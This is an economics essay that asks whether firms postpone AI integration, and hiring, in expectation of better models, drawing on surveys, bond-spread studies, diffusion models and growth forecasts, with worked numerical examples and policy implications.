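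Gandhi and colleagues also tested something closer to expected progress, looking at the three months before and after each of five releases, from ChatGPT to GPT-4o in May 2024. Spreads at exposed firms widened by an average of 1.1 to 2.4 basis points per standard deviation of exposure. If lenders had been unsure only about what AI could already do, each release should have reduced their uncertainty and might have narrowed spreads. The widening suggests that new models made the future of exposed firms harder to predict, perhaps because lenders then expected more progress. Lenders may also have simply concluded that the latest model was a bigger threat to these firms than the one before.

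The higher borrowing costs could not have delayed many AI projects by themselves. On the large insurer's $10 million project, 8 basis points would come to $8,000 a year, compared with savings of at least $300,000 a month. (Insurers were not in the sample, which excluded financial firms.)

The added uncertainty is also modest. The model matches the bond data when a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises the volatility of a firm's value from 29.3% to about 30%. In the standard option formula, with interest and payout rates of 4%, that raises the investment threshold from 2.70 to 2.76 times the cost. If exposed firms cut their investment sharply, uncertainty of this size explains little of the cut. However, a single AI project may be far more uncertain than the firm as a whole, and the bond data don't measure the difference.

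Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, tried to measure uncertainty about AI by counting newspaper articles that mention AI and the economy and use words such as "risk" or "unpredictable". The index jumped when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Because the same event can bring both good news and greater uncertainty, Reyes used a statistical method to separate the two. Once they were separated, a rise in uncertainty lowered share prices, hours worked and wages, with smaller and briefer effects on employment and output.

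That separation is useful for studying uncertainty, but it makes the effect of expected progress harder to find. A widespread belief that next year's models will be much more productive counts as good news, which is part of what Reyes set out to remove from the coverage.

### How widely and deeply firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted with help from three central banks from November 2025 to January 2026, 69% of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates the US share at 18%, using a Census Bureau survey from the same months.

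Part of the gap comes from firm size. The Census figure counts a corner shop the same as a bank, and weighting firms by number of employees raises it to 32%. The wording of the survey question also matters. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 18% said yes, as TechInformed explains.

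British figures vary just as much. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official survey in which 9% of firms used AI in 2023 and an Institute of Directors survey in which 49% did in 2025. In another survey, 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024. This last figure comes closest to measuring integration investment, since firms can use AI without making specific investments in it.

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI have it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. In a 2026 survey of corporate executives, most AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, and firms generally started with small sums. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed executives, and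 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years.

Light use of AI with little integration could mean that firms are waiting for better AI, or that they lack skilled staff, doubt the technology or are still learning. Subscriptions are the cheapest way to start whatever the reason. The mix of spending is also hard to interpret, because training and outside engineering are sunk costs.

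Large firms have the most systems to connect and the most staff to retrain, yet they adopt AI first, which is evidence against a simple version of the waiting argument. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% use AI. Large firms probably adopt first because they can spread a fixed cost over more work. If integration costs $1.0 million and saves $2 per claim, an insurer with 500,000 claims a year recovers the cost in one year, while an insurer with 10,000 would need fifty. The smaller insurer has no profitable project to postpone, so its failure to adopt is not evidence that it is waiting.

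Recruiting staff commits a firm more than buying a subscription does. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of firms with at least one job advert mentioning AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025. Among the 1% of firms that advertised the most jobs, half had mentioned AI in at least one advert.

These figures don't show why a firm has held back. The usual survey question, which asks non-users for their reasons, would miss many of the relevant firms, because an insurer can use AI every day while putting off a new claims system. "Waiting for the technology to mature" would also be a poor answer option, since a manager might choose it out of doubt about today's models rather than because they expect better ones soon. A better approach would be to ask all firms whether they have postponed a project that would already pay for itself, and what they expected to gain by postponing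 it.

### Do managers expect rapid progress?

Managers would delay investment to wait for much better AI only if they expected it to arrive. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. American executives expected 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. These gains are far too small to transform the economy, though they are much larger than the effects most firms had seen.

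The managers were forecasting AI's effect on their own firms, which depends on how fast each firm deploys AI as well as how fast AI improves, so their forecasts don't show that they expect AI to improve slowly. A manager who expected excellent models in 2028 and planned to wait for them before deploying AI would forecast only a small gain by then. A company-wide average can also hide large changes in one department. If an insurer's claims staff are 3% of its workforce and AI lets it handle claims with half of them, productivity across the company rises by only about 1.5%.

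The same executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%. Most of the productivity gain they expected must therefore come from firms that already use AI, either because they will use it more thoroughly or because the models will be better. Only better models are a reason to wait, and the survey figures don't separate the two effects.

US executives expect the largest gains from AI, and the US has more AI users than countries whose executives are less optimistic. This is rough evidence that high expectations aren't leading firms to hold back. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who use AI may come to expect more from it. The comparison again covers use of any kind.

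Executives may not follow AI closely enough to have firm views about the next model. More than two-thirds of those surveyed used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. An insurer's technology chief, who has had to replace a retired model, probably has stronger expectations about rework than its finance director.

Interest rates also provide evidence, though about investors' beliefs rather than managers'. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push interest rates up. Gandhi and colleagues report that Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead found that yields on long-term corporate bonds fell after major AI releases. Gandhi and colleagues consider this consistent with investors expecting productivity gains, which would make companies safer borrowers. It could also mean that investors expected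 slower growth or wanted safer assets. Because the fall has such different possible explanations, bond yields are weak evidence about whether anyone expects rapid progress, let alone whether managers are delaying investment because of it.

### Rising budgets

Firms' spending plans seem inconsistent with widespread delays in AI investment. *Generative AI Is Now A Business Imperative* (Allwork.Space, 2025) reports that 88% of senior leaders in a Wharton survey of 800 American executives planned to increase investment in generative AI. According to Fortune (2025), 82% of senior leaders used generative AI at least weekly, up from 37% in 2023. Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Fortune that it would take a decade to find out how to use the technology, "but it's improving so rapidly".

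A firm could increase its AI budget without doing more integration, by spending all of it on tokens and subscriptions. Budgets can also grow while firms postpone some projects, as happened with computer spending in the 1990s. But many companies have clearly gone beyond subscriptions, since nearly half of the respondents to VentureBeat's survey worked at a company that had already replaced the model in a working system.

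Company accounts provide more direct evidence. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures how exposed firms were to AI in late September 2025, just before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. It compares their capital spending over the next three financial quarters, which ended by June 2026. More exposed firms increased capital spending faster, even compared with similar firms in the same industry.

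*Awaiting the Prompt?* found the opposite for the period after ChatGPT's release, but both results may be right. They cover different years and may measure exposure differently. An exposed firm could be one whose employees do work that AI could take over, or one that sells chips or runs data centres. A data centre adds far more to capital spending than a new claims process does, and firms record some integration work as wages or consulting fees rather than capital spending.

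If the two results reflect a real change in behaviour, the shift from less investment to more fits doubt about existing AI somewhat better than it fits waiting for the next model. Firms learned a great deal between 2023 and 2026 about what AI could do for them, so a delay caused by doubt should have faded. But AI progress sped up over the same period, on METR's measure, so firms waiting for better models had no obvious reason to stop.

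Better models could also have ended the delay at firms that really were waiting for AI to improve. A project that saved too little with GPT-4 to cover the cost of rebuilding it later may have saved enough with the models of late 2025, even though managers still expected to rebuild it. To distinguish this from fading doubt, researchers would need to know how much rework each project involved, because firms that had been waiting should have started with the projects that needed the least.

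### Putting off hiring

Expected progress could also lead a firm to postpone hiring. Suppose an insurer needs another claims adjuster. Recruiting and training one costs $30,000, which the insurer can't recover, and the adjuster's work is worth $20,000 a year more than the salary. If the adjuster stays five years, the insurer gains $70,000. If its managers expect AI to take over the job after one year, they would expect the insurer to lose $10,000 by hiring, so they would do better to pay for overtime or hire a temporary worker.

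The insurer can make this choice without having deployed any AI. It may be delaying both its claims system and its hiring because it expects the same future model.

Hiring has weakened in some of the jobs most exposed to AI. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 35% fall in adverts for the most exposed entry-level positions between 2023 and 2025, and Columbia Business School, summarising research on employers' responses to generative AI, also reports less hiring after ChatGPT's release. Employers may have been anticipating better AI, but AI might already have been doing some of the work, or demand might have been weak for other reasons. *Awaiting the Prompt?* raises the further possibility that firms hired less because they had cut investment, which usually reduces the need for new employees.

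More firms expect AI to cut jobs than have seen it do so. In the Census data, 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the four-country survey, about 20% of firms expected a reduction within three years and roughly 60% expected no effect. The average expected reduction was 0.7%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected cuts and smaller ones expected modest growth in staff.

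A firm that expects to need fewer people in 2028 has a reason to be careful about whom it hires now. But normal turnover can make this unnecessary. If 10% of an insurer's staff leave each year, it can shrink its staff by 0.7% in less than a month by not replacing them, so it doesn't need to stop hiring years in advance. Postponing hiring makes more sense for jobs that managers expect AI to take over entirely, especially if new employees take a long time to train.

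Such delays would be easiest to identify in jobs that today's models do badly but managers expect later ones to do well. A fall in hiring there could not result from AI already doing the work. Firms leaving these jobs unfilled until better models arrive would still need someone to do the work, so overtime and temporary contracts should increase. Reyes found instead that when uncertainty about AI rose, total hours worked fell while employment changed little. That looks more like employers having less work to give out than asking existing staff to do more until better AI arrives.

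## What would such delays mean for forecasts of AI's spread and economic impact?

Surveys can't yet measure how many firms are putting off AI projects until better models arrive, so forecasters have to make an assumption. That assumption affects their forecasts because firms waiting for the same model will probably adopt it at about the same time. AI use could therefore stay low for a while and then rise steeply.

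### A thousand firms

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 firms face the smaller insurer's choice. Each would pay $1.0 million for integration and use the system for three years, and a model due in a year would double the firm's annual savings. The firms differ only in how much today's model would save them, with savings spread evenly from zero to $2.0 million a year.

If firms expect no progress, each deploys now if three years of savings would cover the $1.0 million. That requires savings of at least about $333,000 a year, which 83% of firms would achieve. When the better model arrives, a few more firms find deployment worthwhile.

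If the firms know that the model is coming and that they would have to rebuild everything for it, they follow the interim-saving rule. A firm deploys now only if it would save at least $1.0 million in the first year, enough to pay for the rework. Half of the firms would save that much, so they deploy now.

| What firms expect | Adopt now | Have adopted by next year |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 83% | 87.5% |
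| A better model, with everything to rebuild | 50% | 87.5% |
| A better model, with half the work reusable | 75% | 87.5% |

Low early adoption can therefore precede a steep rise. Suppose a forecaster sees that half of firms have adopted AI and doesn't know that others are waiting. The forecaster might conclude that firms adopt AI only if it saves them at least $1.0 million a year. Since the next model doubles every firm's savings, the forecaster would predict 75% adoption next year, which is 12.5 points too low.

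Adoption would rise from 50% to 75% of firms even if the better model failed to appear. The firms that had waited would have two years left, long enough to justify adopting today's model if it saves them at least $500,000 a year. Another 8% of firms would have waited too long to adopt, because three years of savings would have covered the cost but two would not.

The firms with the most to gain don't wait in any of these cases. So the finding that large firms adopt AI first doesn't rule out that other firms are waiting.

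Real adoption would be less sudden because firms disagree about when better models will come, and some would wait for the model after the next one. If 375 firms began integration in the same year, they would also compete for the same engineers.

### When progress depends on adoption

In this example, the next model arrives regardless of what the firms do. Paul David and Trond Olsen dropped that assumption in *Anticipated Automation* (1984), which models an industry where each firm can buy one new machine. The machine's makers learn from experience, so its price falls as more firms buy it. The firms have rational expectations, meaning here that they correctly foresee the price.

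As David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, explains, each firm buys when

yearly benefit = rk + yearly fall in k,

where k is the machine's price and r is the interest rate. This is the rule for buying a computer, without the wear.

The fall in price now depends on the buyers. If firms expect a rapid fall, many wait, so the makers learn less and the price falls more slowly than expected. David describes expectations and adoption as "hostage to one another". The model solves for the price paths that are consistent with the purchases they would cause.

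Adoption along such a path may follow an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. It may also stop before every firm has bought, or never start. Suppose the machine's price would drop from $1.0 million to $400,000 once 100 firms had bought it, and that it would earn each of 1,000 firms between $20,000 and $45,000 a year. At 5% interest and a stable price, a $1.0 million machine has to earn $50,000 a year to be worth buying, so no firm buys one and the price never drops. At $400,000 it would have to earn only $20,000 a year, and every firm would want one.

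David and Olsen assumed that the machine lasts forever and that no other major innovation replaces it. A firm that has bought one never has to rebuild anything, so their model leaves out the rework that matters most with AI. Their model fits the services around AI better. A consultancy that has connected an AI model to twenty insurers' policy databases can probably connect the twenty-first more cheaply, and insurers who expect this will wait for others to go first. Stokey (2021) likewise argues that early adoption by some users makes later adoption by a broader group easier.

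### Can past lags be carried over to AI?

Many forecasts start from the diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its wide productive use. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's work is a standard reference on these lags. David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* (1986) cites Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve new processes in American coal, steel, brewing and railways. Nine took ten years or longer to reach all the major firms, and five of those took more than twenty.

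AI seems to have spread much faster in its first years. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of US employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet around five. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. But these figures count people who use a technology at all, whereas Mansfield counted firms that had paid for new plant.

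A past lag also reflects how fast people expected the technology to improve, which may be very different for AI. The rule for buying a machine shows how much this could matter. A firm that expects a stable price buys once the yearly benefit reaches rk. If it expects the price to keep falling at a rate λ, it waits until the benefit reaches (r + λ)k. The price has to fall further by a factor of (r + λ)/r before it buys, which takes

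ln(1 + λ/r)/λ years.

Suppose also that the firm at the 90th percentile would gain nine times as much from the machine as the firm at the 10th. The price then has to fall to a ninth of its starting level for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%. At 5% interest, the two lags are as follows.

| Rate at which the price falls (continuous) | Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Extra delay for each firm because it expects the fall |
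|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 44 years | 14 years |
| 20% a year | 11 years | 8 years |
| 50% a year | 4 years | 5 years |

Faster progress shortens both the waiting and the spread of adoption, but it shortens the spread more, so waiting makes up a larger share of the total lag. A forecaster who applied a forty-year lag from a slowly improving technology to AI would probably overestimate the total lag and underestimate the share due to waiting.

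These figures assume that progress only makes the same machine cheaper. In the earlier model, where a firm buys one system and misses every later improvement, faster progress lengthened the wait. AI integration falls somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much of the old work a firm can reuse.

In David's simulations, greater differences among firms also spread adoption over a longer period, even though costs fell equally fast. David makes a related point about hybrid corn, which Zvi Griliches studied state by state in the 1950s. Adoption would rise much more slowly among American farmers as a whole than in any one state, because seed companies reached some states years after others. The lag therefore depends on the group of users as well as the technology, so the lag for large American steelmakers is a poor guide to the lag for small insurers.

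Electrification is one of the best-known cases of a long lag, but there is little sign that factory owners were waiting for better motors. The lag mostly reflects how long old plants stayed in use. A forecaster could reasonably use it as a rough guide to how slowly firms reorganise, but would have to estimate separately any delay caused by firms waiting for better AI.

### Two forecasts that leave out waiting

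In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting extremely rapid AI progress. Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* predicts a "sonic boom" in AI's commercial value. Models between GPT-4 and a fully capable "drop-in remote worker" would need a lot of tedious integration work, but the remote worker would need hardly any because a firm could train it like a new employee. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that this worker would arrive before firms had finished integrating the earlier models, causing the value of AI to jump.

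Firms in this forecast fail to finish in time, rather than deciding to wait. But a firm that believed the forecast would have an unusually strong reason to wait, because it would expect integration to be almost free next year. Even if integration cost nothing next year, half of the 1,000 firms would still deploy now, because they would save at least $1.0 million in the first year. The other half would adopt a year later.

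The first part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that models would improve dramatically, looks about right as of late 2026. Models now work as agents on tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions, and most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity.

The second part remains untested because the drop-in worker doesn't exist yet. None of the six models Epoch AI tested met the standard it expects of its employees, and most companies that changed models needed weeks of engineering to do so. Aschenbrenner expected such a worker by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's predictions with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where decisions are harder to predict. Firms' decisions about reorganising may be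 hard to predict too.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, which Narayanan lists in *AI as Normal Technology* as new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a new method, and an AI code editor is a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change around it.

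Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. For example, an insurer gains little from using AI to read claims in seconds if its customers still wait three weeks for a repair shop.

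They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving rapidly, so they found it strange that readers became more sympathetic to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5. On their account, news about the next model should hardly change how fast firms adopt AI, but it should have a strong effect if firms are waiting for better models.

| Explanation for low use of AI | If a much better model arrives | If progress stalls |
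|---|---|---|
| Integration takes too long (Aschenbrenner) | Value jumps, if the model needs little integration | Firms gradually catch up with existing models |
| People, organisations and laws change slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Slow adoption continues | Slow adoption continues |
| Firms are waiting | Adoption jumps, unless firms expect another such model soon | Adoption rises |

Narayanan and Kapoor's account allows for some delay by people waiting for better AI. Developers now release new capabilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They mostly decide not to, for reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor say may be rational or irrational. Expecting something better next month could be a rational reason.

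One of their own examples shows how quickly low use can end. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. These users had probably been missing out on a better model because choosing it took some effort, not because they were waiting for anything. Aschenbrenner predicted a similar jump among firms once adoption takes little effort. But firms may take longer, because rebuilding a claims department is far harder than picking a model from a menu.

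Others reject the comparison with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could be unprecedented even if they arrive gradually. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), those who expect fast diffusion think advanced AI could adapt itself to each organisation and solve its own integration problems. That would remove much of the rework that gives firms a reason to wait. But a firm that expects such a system within a year has more reason to wait for it, so adoption could be slowest just before it becomes very fast.

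### What growth models assume

Economists also forecast AI's effects with models of the whole economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one of the most detailed. In it, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks. Part of the extra output then pays for further AI investment.

GATE models the expectations of a single imaginary planner who controls the economy, not those of firms deciding whether to adopt AI. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop and invests more in it now because it will be productive later. In an optional version, the planner is unsure how much computing power each task requires and learns from experience, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment.

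In GATE, once AI can do a task, the planner only has to assign computing power to it. GATE also assumes that the best available models do every automated task, so there are no old systems to rebuild. An insurer in GATE would in effect switch to each new model on the day of its release, at no cost.

GATE makes it expensive to expand computing power and other capital quickly. These adjustment costs rise more than proportionally with the speed of expansion, so a planner who expects much better AI has a reason to start building early and spread the work out. A user therefore can't imitate slow integration by raising these costs, since a firm that expects rework has a reason to start late.

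Adding waiting to GATE could change its results a great deal, because it assumes that tasks depend on one another. With one of the values it allows for this dependence, an economy's total labour input is

T = 1/(average of 1/Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the amount of each task that people and AI do. Without AI, let every Tᵢ be 1, so T is also 1. If AI multiplies the amount done by ten in half of all tasks, and workers stay in their old tasks, T rises to 1.82. If firms have deployed AI in only half of those tasks, T is 1.29. They have done half of the possible automation and get about a third of the gain, because the unautomated tasks hold back the rest.

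Among the 1,000 firms, waiting reduced savings less than it reduced adoption, because the firms that waited had the least to gain. The loss for a whole economy would depend on which tasks went unautomated. Delays in automating windscreen claims would matter little to other firms, but delays in automating something they all rely on, such as loan approval, could matter a lot.

GATE also has omissions that could make its forecasts too low. The main one is that AI doesn't speed up research outside AI itself.

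### Lost savings and the productivity J-curve

If the 1,000 firms foresee the better model and must rebuild everything, 40% fewer deploy in the first year than if they expect no progress, but the firms' combined savings are only 23% lower. The table shows averages across all 1,000 firms, including those that never adopt.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms expect no progress** | | | |
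| Savings | $0.97m | $1.93m | $1.93m |
| Integration investment | $0.83m | $0.79m | none |
| **Firms foresee the better model** | | | |
| Savings | $0.75m | $1.97m | $1.97m |
| Integration investment | $0.50m | $0.88m | none |

If firms foresee the better model, their savings start lower but end slightly higher. Without that foresight, some firms have just paid to integrate the old model when the new one arrives and don't find it worth paying again. Over three years, firms with foresight save $0.15 million less on average but spend $0.25 million less on integration, leaving them about $0.1 million ahead. An economist looking only at the first year would see a loss from waiting, even though the firms benefited from it.

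In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out another well-known explanation for weak productivity figures. Firms adopting a new technology spend a lot on training, software and reorganising work, much of which official statistics don't count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high when the investments pay off. On a graph, it dips and then climbs in a J shape. The large insurer would show this pattern, because it would spend $10 million over eighteen months before its new claims system saved any money.

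*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the lack of visible economic effects so far fits either slow integration or the early part of a J-curve. Waiting would fit too. But firms on a J-curve are investing heavily in integration that has yet to show results, while firms that are waiting have little to show because they have invested little. In the example, if statisticians treat integration as an ordinary cost, waiting even makes the first year look better, because savings exceed that cost by $0.25 million instead of $0.14 million.

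Whether firms are already investing in integration or still waiting matters for forecasts. Spending already under way on a J-curve should start to pay off within a few years even if AI stops improving, while firms that have been waiting still have to do all the work. To tell the two cases apart, economists would need good figures for integration investment, which data on capital spending only partly capture.

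Productivity growth also tends to peak later than the pace of adoption. In David's simplest model of the link between them, the economy's productivity depends on the share of output made with a new technique that lets each worker produce more. If the technique doubles output per worker, productivity rises by 5.6% when its share of output goes from 10% to 20%, and by 9.1% when the share goes from 80% to 90%. Both steps save the same amount of labour, but the second saves a larger proportion because the economy needs much less labour by then. The year in which the most firms adopt AI may therefore come before the year of fastest productivity growth.

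### Lower revenue for AI developers

Firms that wait also pay developers less, which could slow the progress they are waiting for. Suppose developers receive a tenth of what the 1,000 firms save. The developers' first-year revenue is $97 million if the firms expect no progress, but $75 million if they foresee the better model and must rebuild everything.

This effect partly corrects itself, because slower progress gives firms less reason to wait. If the loss of revenue delayed the better model by three months, a firm that deployed now would have fifteen months to earn back the rework cost. The share of firms deploying immediately would rise from 50% to 60%, and first-year revenue would recover to $84 million.

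The feedback is stronger if the next model depends entirely on this year's sales. Suppose the developer can finish it only if at least 60% of firms deploy now. If all firms are sure the model will come, only 50% deploy and it doesn't come. If they are all sure it won't, 83% deploy and it does. The only belief consistent with the firms' behaviour is that the model has an 80% chance of coming, in which case exactly 60% deploy. This example is a cruder version of the circularity that David and Olsen studied.

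In practice, developers depend much less on integration by ordinary firms. Subscriptions and coding tools bring in money without large integration projects. Investors who expect a surge of customers later may pay for research now, as GATE's planner does. If AI takes over more of AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, developers will benefit from their own models whether or not insurers do. Waiting would slow progress most if investors took low adoption as a sign that customers didn't want AI.

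### When governments promote faster progress

In a 1986 chapter, David warned governments that promoting faster innovation can paradoxically delay adoption. He complained that American policy concentrated on innovation and largely ignored adoption, although a technology has economic value only when people use it.

Of the 1,000 firms, 83% would deploy now if the better model were two years away. None would gain by waiting, because only one year would remain in which to use it. If a government research programme brought the model forward by a year, that share would fall to 50%, but the firms' average net gain over the three years would rise from $2.3 million to $3.3 million, before counting the programme's cost. A drop in adoption is therefore not enough to show that such a policy has failed.

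A delay also does not show that firms are making a mistake. David argued that there is a best time to adopt, and that a government has grounds to intervene only if the best time for a firm differs from the best time for society. In David and Olsen's model, faster adoption than firms would choose can be best for society, even though firms have perfect information and compete freely, because each purchase helps the machine's makers learn, which benefits later buyers.

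Early adopters also teach other buyers. Frick and Ishii (2024) model consumers who know they can learn about an uncertain product from those who try it first, so everyone has a reason to wait. Suppose that each firm that deploys AI now gives the others lessons worth a total of $0.2 million. A firm that must rebuild everything deploys if it saves at least $1.0 million in the first year, but society gains if the firm saves at least $0.8 million. Society would therefore do best if 60% of firms deployed now, and a tenth of all firms wait too long.

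A government could correct this by paying $0.2 million to every firm that deploys now, but it would also have to pay the 500 that would have deployed anyway. The total cost would be $120 million, while the 100 extra firms would add only $10 million to society's gains. If collecting the taxes did more than about 8 cents of economic damage per dollar, the subsidy would do more harm than good. Writing about adoption policy in general, David similarly concluded that faster is not always better.

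How quickly a technology is adopted also depends on who buys it. *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation* compares several kinds of market and finds that buyers who form a joint venture adopt more slowly than is best for society, because they want to protect the value of their existing equipment. If insurers bought AI together through an industry body, they might wait too long for the same reason.

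In other cases, firms don't wait long enough. In the earlier race between two insurers, the first started two years too early. Part of what a firm gains by moving first is business taken from its rivals, which doesn't benefit society.

Waiting could also make adoption harder on workers, because more firms would adopt at the same time. About 40 of the 1,000 firms adopt for the first time in the second year if they expect no progress, compared with 375 if they foresee progress and have to rebuild fully. If those 375 firms all cut claims staff at once, adjusters would have more trouble finding new jobs than if the cuts were spread over several years.

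Reducing rework would be a more promising policy. If half of the firms' work became reusable, 75% of them would deploy now instead of 50%, without any delay to the better model. A government could help by requiring AI suppliers to let customers take their prompts, test cases and records elsewhere, or by encouraging standard ways of connecting models to other software.

David also saw a danger in the timing of government standards. If a government waits so that companies can keep experimenting, buyers hold back because they don't know which system others will choose, but if it sets standards too early, it may shut out a better design. A standard format for claims records would carry little of this risk, since any future model could read them. A standard for how AI agents work together could soon be out of date.
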